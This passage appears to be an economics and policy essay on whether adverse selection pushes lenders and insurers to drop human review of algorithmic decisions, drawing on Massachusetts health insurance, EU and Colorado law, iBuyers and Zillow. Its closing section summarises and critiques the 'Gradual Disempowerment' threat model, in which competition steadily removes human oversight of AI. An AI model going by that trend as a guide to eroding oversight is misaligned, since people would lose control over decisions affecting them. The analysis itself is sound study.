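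The people with the lowest incomes paid nothing for any plan, so Kong and colleagues could use them as a comparison group when an insurer changed its price. They estimated that a $1 increase in a plan's price raised its members' average cost by about $1.12, because healthy members left. An insurer in this position can't cover its costs by charging more, and it can increase its profit margin by charging less. Its competitors can do the same, so the insurers keep undercutting each other.

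For an insurer to survive alongside competitors, Kong and colleagues show that it needs:

1/η > (AC − MC) + F

Here η is the share of its customers that an insurer loses when it raises its price by $1, and 1/η is the markup it can charge. AC is the average cost of its customers, MC is the cost of those it would gain by cutting its price slightly, and F is its fixed cost per customer. The difference between AC and MC equals s/η, where s is the rise in average cost for each $1 increase in price. Without fixed costs, the condition therefore simplifies to s < 1, and an estimate of 1.12 for s does not meet it.

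In Massachusetts, price floors, extra subsidies for the more expensive plans, and risk adjustment kept several insurers in the market. Risk adjustment moves money from insurers with healthier customers to those with sicker ones. Kong and colleagues simulated the market with the state's rather weak risk adjustment but without the other two policies. Of four potential insurers, only CeltiCare, which had the lowest costs and the narrowest choice of hospitals, survived. It charged $475 a month, while the average member's medical costs were $379. Two insurers survived when the simulation left out CeltiCare or included existing members who were reluctant to switch.

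In the simulated market, a price floor of $393 lowered the price from $475 to $393. The floor stopped insurers from undercutting each other to the point of making losses, so two more entered. The size of the fall depends on the $475 ceiling, which Kong and colleagues imposed because everyone in the simulation had to buy a plan and a monopolist could otherwise have charged any price.

The Massachusetts insurers could attract healthier people without predicting anyone's health better than their rivals. The study therefore shows how strong selection can be when each plan has a single price, but not how much stronger it would be if some insurers predicted health more accurately than others.

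There is also some evidence from real markets that selection drives insurers out. Under the Affordable Care Act, a temporary federal programme reimbursed insurers for part of the cost of their most expensive members. After it ended, the average number of insurers in a county fell from 4.9 in 2016 to 2.4 in 2018. Kong and colleagues compared states that had relied on the programme to different degrees, and attribute only about 20% of the decline to the programme's end.

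### How risk adjustment removes the gain

Suppose two health insurers both have to charge $1,000 a year. Half of their combined 1,000 customers cost $500 a year and half cost $1,500. One insurer advertises at running clubs, attracts 300 low-risk and 100 high-risk customers, and earns $100,000. The other insurer has 200 low-risk and 400 high-risk customers and loses $100,000.

Now a regulator collects $500 from insurers for each low-risk customer and pays them $500 for each high-risk one. The first insurer pays in $150,000 and gets back $50,000, and the second pays in $100,000 and gets back $200,000, so both break even. Every customer is worth the same to an insurer, so advertising at running clubs is no longer profitable.

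Real schemes compensate insurers for only part of the difference in costs. Kong and colleagues represent the strength of risk adjustment by a number λ between 0 and 1:

payment to the insurer = price × (customer's cost / average cost)^λ

If λ is 1, an insurer that charges $1,000 receives $500 for a low-risk customer and $1,500 for a high-risk one, as in the example. The table shows the formula's results for that example and how many insurers survived in the Massachusetts simulation without price floors.

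| λ | Profit on a low-risk customer in the example | Insurers in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | 1 |
| 0.10 (roughly Commonwealth Care's scores) | $433 | 1 |
| 0.24 (roughly the Affordable Care Act's scores) | $347 | 1 |
| 0.60 | $160 | 2 |
| 0.70 | $116 | 3 |
| 0.80 | $74 | 4 |
| 1 | $0 | 4 |

Kong and colleagues doubt that current methods can reach 0.80. They also found that customers did best with λ at 0.5 and a price floor of $380 rather than with perfect risk adjustment, because some competition for healthy customers keeps prices down.

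Risk adjustment is only as accurate as the regulator's predictions. If some of the high-risk customers in the example cost $1,200 and others $1,800, but the regulator pays an extra $500 for each, an insurer that can recognise and attract the $1,200 customers earns $300 on each. In the Massachusetts data, the state's own risk scores explained 6% of the variation in costs and the method used under the Affordable Care Act explained 27%, which leaves plenty of variation for an insurer with a better model to exploit.

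### Whether restrictions help customers

Thomas argues that a single price can increase "loss coverage", the share of a population's expected losses that insurance pays for. Suppose 800 people each have a 1% chance of a loss and 200 each have a 4% chance, so each group has eight expected losses. Half of each group buys insurance when the price matches their risk. The table shows two ways the groups might respond to a single price, with prices as a percentage of the amount insured.

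| Pricing | Break-even price | Low-risk people insured | High-risk people insured | Expected losses insured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | 1% and 4% | 400 | 100 | 8 of 16 |
| Single price, moderate response | 2% | 300 | 150 | 9 of 16 |
| Single price, stronger response | 2.15% | 200 | 125 | 7 of 16 |

Under the moderate response, insurance covers more losses with fewer policies, because each high-risk buyer accounts for four times as many losses as a low-risk one. Thomas concludes that some adverse selection is good for the public, though the amount in the last row is too much.

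Economists who defend risk classification emphasise what low-risk people lose when the law requires a single price. Suppose low-risk people cost $500 to insure and would pay up to $700, while the other half of the population costs $1,500. A single price would have to start at $1,000, so the low-risk people would go without insurance and the price would rise to $1,500, which high-risk people would have paid without the rule. If only 10% of the population is high-risk, however, a single price of $600 is enough to cover costs. Everyone buys insurance, and each high-risk person saves $900.

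Dionne and Rothschild argue that a government can always do better than a ban, even if it wants to help high-risk people. Under a ban, insurers may sell low-risk customers only partial cover, as in Rothschild and Stiglitz's 1976 model. In a 2011 paper, Casey Rothschild proposed that the government instead give everyone basic insurance at a single price, set to transfer as much money to high-risk people as the ban did. The government could then lift the ban and let private insurers price additional cover by risk. High-risk people would keep their subsidy, and some low-risk people could buy fuller cover.

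This is a good argument for basic public insurance, but a weaker one for lifting a ban where a government has no plans to provide such insurance. Dionne and Rothschild urge "extreme caution" because a government may not know how large the subsidy should be, especially when classification methods are changing quickly. Thomas thinks there is no real-world evidence that such schemes always beat a ban. Neither argument about coverage matters much for compulsory car insurance, where everyone has to buy cover and a restriction mainly changes who pays for it.

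### Why lenders might prefer nominal reviewers

A law that requires human review lets a person overrule the model's predictions but doesn't change the predictions themselves. Such laws usually give the right to a review to people whom a firm has turned down, so reviews are expensive for the firm if the reviewers are less accurate than the model.

In the earlier lending example, the model lender refuses 90 good borrowers and 80 bad ones. Suppose they all ask for a review, and the reviewers approve 72 of the good ones and 32 of the bad ones, as the human lender's underwriters did. At 5% interest on loans of €1,000, the lender earns €3,600 on the good loans and loses €32,000 on the bad ones. The net loss comes from worse selection, and the reviewers' wages would add to it.

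For the lender to break even on these loans, reviewers would have to be about 18 times as likely to approve a good applicant as a bad one. Reviewers who obtain new evidence could come closer to that ratio than underwriters who look at an application form. If reviewers fall short of it, the lender has a strong incentive to appoint ones who uphold nearly every refusal. That incentive is stronger if some rivals are exempt from the duty.

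### Human review in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the person have a human intervene and contest the decision.

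Article 22 binds nearly every firm that competes for individual customers, including foreign firms that sell to people in the EU, but it doesn't protect companies that apply for loans. Refusing someone a loan clearly counts as a significant effect, but charging a slightly higher premium may not. The article therefore does little to stop an insurer from using finer pricing to attract low-risk drivers.

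Human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change it, according to guidance from European data protection authorities. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. A lender therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever a bought score implies, though the court didn't specify how much reliance is too much.

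In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 to make clear that a firm may use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The change would make it easier for firms to automate the first decision and offer review only afterwards.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness and AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Car and home insurance are not on the list. A firm that uses a high-risk system must assign trained people with the authority to oversee it, and the system's design must let them understand and override its output. The Act doesn't require anyone to review each application, so one qualified employee could oversee thousands of automated loan decisions.

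These duties were not yet in force in late 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment giving firms more time took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start date for credit assessment and other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already in use by the start date until someone significantly changes their design. An established lender could therefore keep an old model without meeting the duties that a new competitor would face from the beginning.

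### Colorado's rule for 2027

Colorado's law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, is more specific about what a reviewer must do. It covers lending and insurance, including underwriting and pricing. A customer can ask for "meaningful human review" if an automated system materially influenced a decision to refuse them or to offer a price so much worse that it effectively limits access. The reviewer must be trained, consider the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the system's output and have the authority to overrule it. The reviewer also must not "default to the system output".

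However, a firm has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender facing losses like those in the example might argue that offering it isn't commercially reasonable. The review also comes after the refusal, so a lender can still automate every initial decision.

Governor Polis signed Colorado's act in May 2026. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) describes it as much narrower than the law it replaced, which would have required impact assessments and reasonable care. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date for both the act and California's rules on automated decisions.

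The act may not bind every rival equally. It applies to banks, which will have to show customers the data behind a refusal, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) reports that the act also covers some data that California's rules exempt. But some organisations already complying with other legal duties would be exempt, according to a summary of the bill by BillTrack50, which tracks legislation.

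A lender whose underwriters reach their own decisions could avoid the duty, because the act applies only when a system's output affects the outcome. Draft rules from October 2026 presume that the output had an effect whenever the decision-maker saw it and the decision matched it. The lender can rebut this by showing that the underwriter independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that the presumption penalises accurate systems and discourages firms from employing reviewers. But an underwriter who weighs the evidence and agrees with the model makes the same decision as one who simply clicks "approve", so only some record of how the underwriter reached the decision can distinguish the two.

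The draft rules would also let customers see the final score a system gave them. Crenshaw warns that people could use these scores to figure out how a firm's model works. If competitors did so, the disclosure rule might narrow the accuracy gap between firms more than the human review would.

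## Whether the same pressure would remove human review in other markets

Lending and insurance have features that many other markets lack. A hospital that misreads scans doesn't attract sicker patients as a result, and a defendant can't move a case to a court with a better model. Adverse selection would push firms in another market to drop human review only if five conditions held.

- Rivals judge the same cases. If nobody else assesses a firm's customers, an accurate rival has no way to pick out the good ones.
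- Cases can move between rivals. Good customers have to be able to leave, or rejected ones to arrive.
- Whoever makes the decision bears the cost of a mistake. A lender loses its own money when a borrower defaults, but a broker who earns a commission on each loan does not.
- The judgment affects whom a firm accepts or on what terms. A better prediction attracts nobody if every customer gets the same offer as before.
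- Review makes the final judgment less accurate. If reviewers improve on the model, adverse selection is a reason to keep them.

A firm may also drop human review because it is slow or expensive. A firm with only that motive would keep reviewers who worked instantly and for free, but one worried about their accuracy would still drop them.

If human review adds $50 to the cost of every case, a firm can raise its price by $50, losing some good customers and some bad ones. But if review makes the firm's judgments worse than a rival's, raising the price mostly drives away good customers, as it did for the single-price insurer.

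### What a $50 review has to achieve

Suppose a lender spends $50 reviewing each application for a $20,000 loan and loses half the principal, or $10,000, when a borrower defaults. Reviewing 1,000 applications costs $50,000, so the reviews pay for themselves if they prevent five defaults, which lowers the chance of default by 0.5 percentage points.

Reviewers have to catch a larger share of bad loans when there are fewer of them. They have to catch one in eight if 4% of borrowers would default, but half if only 1% would. They also have to avoid turning away good borrowers. If the lender earns $600 on each repaid loan, refusing 17 good borrowers costs more than stopping one bad loan saves.

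Review also takes time, and a good applicant can often borrow elsewhere in the meantime. If 50 of the 1,000 applicants accept a faster offer, and all of them would have repaid, the lender loses $30,000 in profit. Its reviewers now have to stop eight bad loans to justify their cost. In general:

required fall in the chance of default = (cost of a review + share of applicants lost × profit on a good loan) / loss on a default

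| Good applicants lost per 1,000 | Lost profit | Bad loans the reviewers must stop | Required fall in the chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 5 | 0.5 points |
| 50 | $30,000 | 8 | 0.8 points |
| 100 | $60,000 | 11 | 1.1 points |
| 200 | $120,000 | 17 | 1.7 points |

Bad applicants are more likely to wait for a slow lender's decision, because fewer lenders want them. If 40 of the 1,000 applicants are bad and 200 good ones leave before review, the share of bad applicants rises from 4% to 5%. So a slow lender can suffer from adverse selection even if it judges applicants better than any other lender. It could fix this by reviewing faster, or by having people review only the applications its model can't classify with confidence.

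### Appeals and audits

A lender can avoid most of the delay by letting its model decide immediately and offering human review only to applicants the model refuses. If the model refuses 100 of the 1,000 applicants and 30 of them appeal, the reviews cost $1,500 instead of $50,000. The 900 approved applicants don't have to wait, so they have no reason to go to a faster lender.

Appeals can still make the lender's loans worse, as in the earlier example of reviewers who reconsidered refused applicants. But that loss is limited to the refusals that reviewers overturn, whereas reviewers who examine every case can also overturn good decisions that no applicant would have appealed.

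Auditing a sample puts even less pressure on the lender. If auditors check 50 of the 1,000 decisions afterwards, the lender pays $2,500, no applicant waits and no offer changes. A rival can't profit from an auditor's mistake unless the mistake leads the lender to change its model. But an audit comes too late for the people whose cases were decided wrongly. A firm under competitive pressure may therefore move its reviewers to appeals and audits without getting rid of them all.

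### How four other markets compare

The table gives a rough idea of how well the argument fits four other kinds of decision.

| Condition | House buying | Hiring | Medical diagnosis | Courts and benefit offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals judge the same cases | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Cases can move between rivals | Yes | Yes | Partly | Rarely |
| Decision-maker bears the cost of error | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Very little |
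| Judgment affects acceptance or terms | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Review makes the judgment less accurate | Probably not | Varies | Varies | Varies |

House buying is the closest match to lending, and it has the best evidence. But there the better-informed party is often a person.

### Companies that make instant offers for houses

iBuyers are companies, such as Opendoor and Offerpad, that use an automated valuation to make a cash offer for a house within hours and then resell it. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, found that American iBuyers paid about 3.6% less than other buyers did for similar houses, which cost the average seller about $9,000. In return, sellers avoided an ordinary sale, which took about 90 days.

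Sellers know things that aren't in the algorithm's data, such as whether the neighbours neglect their house. Suppose two houses look identical in the data, but one is worth $310,000 and the other $290,000. An iBuyer values both at $300,000 and offers $289,000 for each. If waiting for an ordinary sale would cost each owner the equivalent of $25,000, both accept, and the iBuyer gets houses worth $300,000 on average.

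If houses are selling within weeks, waiting might cost an owner only $8,000. The owner of the better house then refuses the offer, and this informational rather than competitive adverse selection leaves the iBuyer with only the house worth $290,000. The iBuyer pays $1,000 less than that house is worth, which won't cover repairs and the cost of reselling.

The iBuyers' choices fit this explanation. They bought no houses in the quarter of the market that was hardest to value from recorded features, and they earned the least on the harder houses they did buy. When Buchak and colleagues simulated the market without the iBuyers' ability to tell a good house from a bad one when both had the same recorded features, the iBuyers' market share fell from about 5% to just over 1%.

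A thorough inspection would tell an iBuyer more about a home, but *iBuyer vs Agent*, by Zhang, Lu and Gui, notes that iBuyers buy too quickly to do one and rely on what sellers report. In Buchak and colleagues' simulation, a buyer that was as accurate as an iBuyer but took ten days longer won less than 1% of the market. A buyer that took 90 days won almost none of it, even with perfect information.

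Adverse selection therefore gives an iBuyer a reason to send a person to look at the house, but the need for speed discourages it. Speed matters unusually much here because most people who sell to iBuyers are in a hurry. Someone who wants a cheaper mortgage may be more willing to wait ten days.

### Zillow's exit in 2021

Zillow (2021) announced on 2 November that it would close its iBuyer business, Zillow Offers. It reduced the value of houses in its accounts by about $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. According to Michigan Public (2021), Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032. The reduction came to about $31,000 per house bought.

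Buchak and colleagues think the housing market in 2021 was "ripe for extensive adverse selection". In June 2021 the typical house found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67% of American metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier, so owners of good houses had little reason to accept a discount for a quick sale. In a simulation of a market this fast, about 80% of the houses that an iBuyer judged to be in good condition and bought were not in good condition. Other iBuyers seem to have cut their purchases in late 2021, while Zillow kept expanding.

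Zillow's losses may have other explanations. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices had proved much harder to forecast than the company expected. A forecast that is too high for a whole city causes losses even if the sellers have no special knowledge.

Investors who sued Zillow blame people as well as the algorithm. They allege that an initiative called Project Ketchup added human adjustments to the algorithm's recommendations, raising offers by 4 to 8%, according to Midpage's case summary, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2022). If so, human intervention made Zillow's prices less accurate and attracted more sellers whose houses it overvalued. The allegation remains unproven, and a judge has scheduled the trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

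The best way to separate these explanations would be to compare the houses Zillow bought with similar ones nearby. If Zillow's houses resold for less than others with the same recorded features, the sellers probably knew about problems that Zillow missed. If all the houses sold for less than Zillow forecast, the forecast was probably the cause. Zillow's published results don't contain enough detail to tell.

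### Investors who moved to harder houses

Raymond (2025), in *The Market Effects of Algorithms*, studied what happens to human buyers when algorithms enter their market. The study used the fact that counties in four southern American states moved their property records from paper to databases at different times. The change made it much cheaper to value houses by algorithm, and investors that used algorithms soon made about 20% of all investors' house purchases.

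Investors that relied on human judgment bought as many houses as before, but more of them were houses that are difficult to value from data. The prices of those houses rose by 4%. A person can notice the quality of the bathroom tiles or the noise from the street, so these investors had an advantage where the records contained little information.

Raymond also checked whether the algorithms were overpaying. Before the records went digital, houses with minority owners sold for 5.8% less than similar houses nearby with white owners, and algorithmic investors bought a disproportionate number of them. If the lower prices reflected faults that only people could see, the algorithmic investors should have earned less on these houses. They did not, which suggests that human buyers had been undervaluing these houses.

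The price gap then shrank to 3.2% overall, and from 8.9% to 1.9% among houses bought by human investors. Competition from algorithms seems to have changed the prices human investors paid without driving them out of the market. But algorithmic investors still made only about 2% of all purchases, and human investors might find it harder to stay in the market if that share grew. Raymond also classified firms partly by whether they disclosed using algorithms, so some investors counted as human may have used them without disclosing it.

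### Hiring

Employers judge many of the same candidates, and someone whom one employer rejects can apply to the next. If the first employer judges more accurately, the harm to the second depends on how many people the first has already hired. Suppose 50 of 100 candidates would do a job well, and 90% of the people the first employer hires are good. If it hires ten people, 41 of the remaining 90 are good, so a second employer that chose at random would have a 46% chance of getting a good worker, down from 50%. If the first employer hires 40 people, only 14 of the remaining 60 are good, and that chance falls to 23%.

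A lender often approves most of its applicants, but an employer with one vacancy turns nearly everyone away. Being rejected for a job is therefore weaker evidence about a person than being refused a loan. Adverse selection should be weak in hiring unless large employers with accurate models hire much of the available talent.

An employer that pays everyone in a job the same wage can also lose its best current workers to a rival that can recognise them and offer them more. It keeps the others, which puts it in much the same position as the insurer that charged every driver the same price.

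Research that Raymond cites found that algorithms can improve decisions about whom to interview. But an interviewer may learn something that isn't on a CV, and may persuade a good candidate to take the job. For employers that receive thousands of applications, the cost of reading them all is a simpler reason to let software do the first round of screening.

### Diagnosis, courts and benefit offices

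A clinic that reads scans for a fixed fee is paid the same whether or not a reading is right. Its mistakes can harm patients, damage its reputation and lead to lawsuits, but they don't leave it with patients who cost more to serve. If another clinic is known to be more accurate, both healthy and sick patients have reason to go there. The first clinic might then drop human reviewers who make its readings less accurate, but it would do so because of ordinary competition over quality, not adverse selection.

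The argument fits better when a medical provider receives a fixed sum to cover all of a patient's care. Such a provider gains by attracting healthy people, as the Massachusetts health insurers did. To do that, it needs to predict what patients will cost, but doctors can keep reviewing diagnoses without affecting those predictions.

Courts differ even more from lenders. A defendant usually can't ask a more accurate court for bail, and a judge doesn't bear the harm from crimes committed by someone they release. Raymond cites 2018 work by Kleinberg and co-authors, which found that relying on algorithms for bail decisions could reduce crime, jail populations and racial disparities at the same time. Those benefits may be a good reason to use an algorithm, but they are unrelated to the risk of losing good cases to a rival.

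A benefit office loses public money when it accepts a false claim, and it may attract more false claims if people learn that it is easy to deceive. But genuine claimants can't leave for an office with a better model, so the office doesn't face competitive adverse selection. If it drops human review, the reason is more likely to be a tight budget or a long queue of claims.

### Whether clients want a person involved

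A firm can keep making slower or more expensive decisions if its customers value having a person involved. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues tested how customers respond to human involvement at two branches of a large German savings bank in 2021. They trained a model on about a million past loans to predict which personal loans would default. They then asked 27 bankers to advise on whether to invest in such loans, before and after seeing the model's risk rating.

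The bankers' final recommendations differed from the model's 30% of the time. Their accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With so few bankers, the experiment can't rule out a small loss of accuracy.

Next, the researchers gave 130 customers €100 to invest or keep for each of ten real loans. Customers decided once on their own and again after receiving advice. One group heard that the advice came from the model, and another heard that it came from a banker working with the model. A third group received the banker's advice without learning that a model had contributed.

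Customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when they knew a banker had worked with the model than when the advice came from the model alone. The difference was 21 points for riskier loans and not statistically significant for safer ones. Hiding the model's role made no significant difference, so customers seem to have responded to the banker rather than to the combination of banker and model.

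An online experiment with 87 people gave similar results, even though everyone received identical advice and was told it was right about 70% of the time. Yang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust. In the bank experiment, customers with a banker's advice also earned more from their investments. But the advice they saw for each loan was the bankers' most common recommendation, which would hide an individual reviewer's mistakes.

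The customers didn't pick their adviser and the advice was free, so following it differs from choosing a bank or paying for a review. Some firms still seem to expect clients to care whether a human is involved. Yang and colleagues note that Vanguard offers access to human experts alongside its AI-based advice, while its competitor Wealthfront is fully automated.

A lender would also need to know which customers prefer human review. Offering it could attract riskier applicants if the people who most want it have a poor credit record to explain, or safer applicants if they are good borrowers whom models misjudge.

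### When it pays to be right where rivals are wrong

Accuracy affects competition differently when customers are looking for an accurate prediction about themselves, such as a good recommendation. Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, model a market in which each customer chooses at random among the firms that are right about them. A customer about whom every firm is wrong buys from nobody. With two firms, each firm's market share is:

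market share = (its accuracy + the share of customers about whom only it is right) / 2

Suppose both firms use the same model, which is right about 80% of customers. Each firm gets 40% of the market, and neither firm serves the other 20%. One firm then switches to a model that is right about only 70% of customers, but these include everyone the old model got wrong. The firm now has that 20% to itself, so its market share rises to 45%. The firm that kept the old model gets 55%, because it shares fewer of its customers than before.

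Einav and Rosenfeld found that firms often gained by giving up overall accuracy to win customers whom their competitors' models got wrong. In one experiment with three firms, the most successful had 36% of the market with a model that was right less than half the time. A firm might likewise keep human reviewers who lower its overall accuracy if they are right about customers whom every other firm gets wrong.

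This result doesn't carry over to lending, because borrowers react differently to mistakes. In Einav and Rosenfeld's market, a customer avoids a firm that is wrong about them, whereas a risky borrower whom a lender mistakes for a safe one gladly accepts a cheap loan. A lender can still profit from recognising good borrowers whom its rivals refuse, but it loses money when it misjudges bad ones.

In *Bias-Variance Games* (2019), Feng, Gradwohl and colleagues studied two firms competing for a customer who chooses whichever makes the closer prediction. They show that a firm can lose customers by making its predictions more consistent. If its rival is almost perfect, a firm whose predictions are always wrong by the same amount never wins, while one with erratic predictions is occasionally close enough to win. An erratic insurer also wins customers, but they tend to be those whose claims it has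 underestimated. Inconsistent human reviewers could therefore help a firm that competes on accuracy but hurt an insurer.

### The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*

Some researchers expect competition to remove people from decisions throughout society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that steady improvements in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and governments without any sudden takeover. They expect voting and consumer choices to give people less control as AI replaces human work and thinking.

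Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that insist on strict human oversight will become uncompetitive because their rivals will use AI to make better and faster decisions on a larger scale. Some rivals will also benefit from gaps in regulation. They attribute the pressure on courts and government offices to rivalry between states, the search for efficiency and the desire for control. They consider mandatory human oversight mostly a stopgap.

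This argument doesn't rely on adverse selection. A company that makes decisions slowly or badly can fall behind even if its customers are no worse than its competitors', so the argument can apply to a newspaper or a ministry as well as a bank. In markets like lending, adverse selection would add to the pressure on companies with inaccurate reviewers. But where reviewers improve on the model, adverse selection works against the trend that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

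How long reviewers can improve on models depends partly on how far the models advance. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, these scenarios share the assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption. In the example of the $20,000 loans, a model that lets through 40 bad loans in every 1,000 leaves many for reviewers to catch. If a better model let through only four, even reviewers who caught all of them would save the lender just $40,000, while the reviews would still cost $50,000, so the lender would have a reason to drop review.
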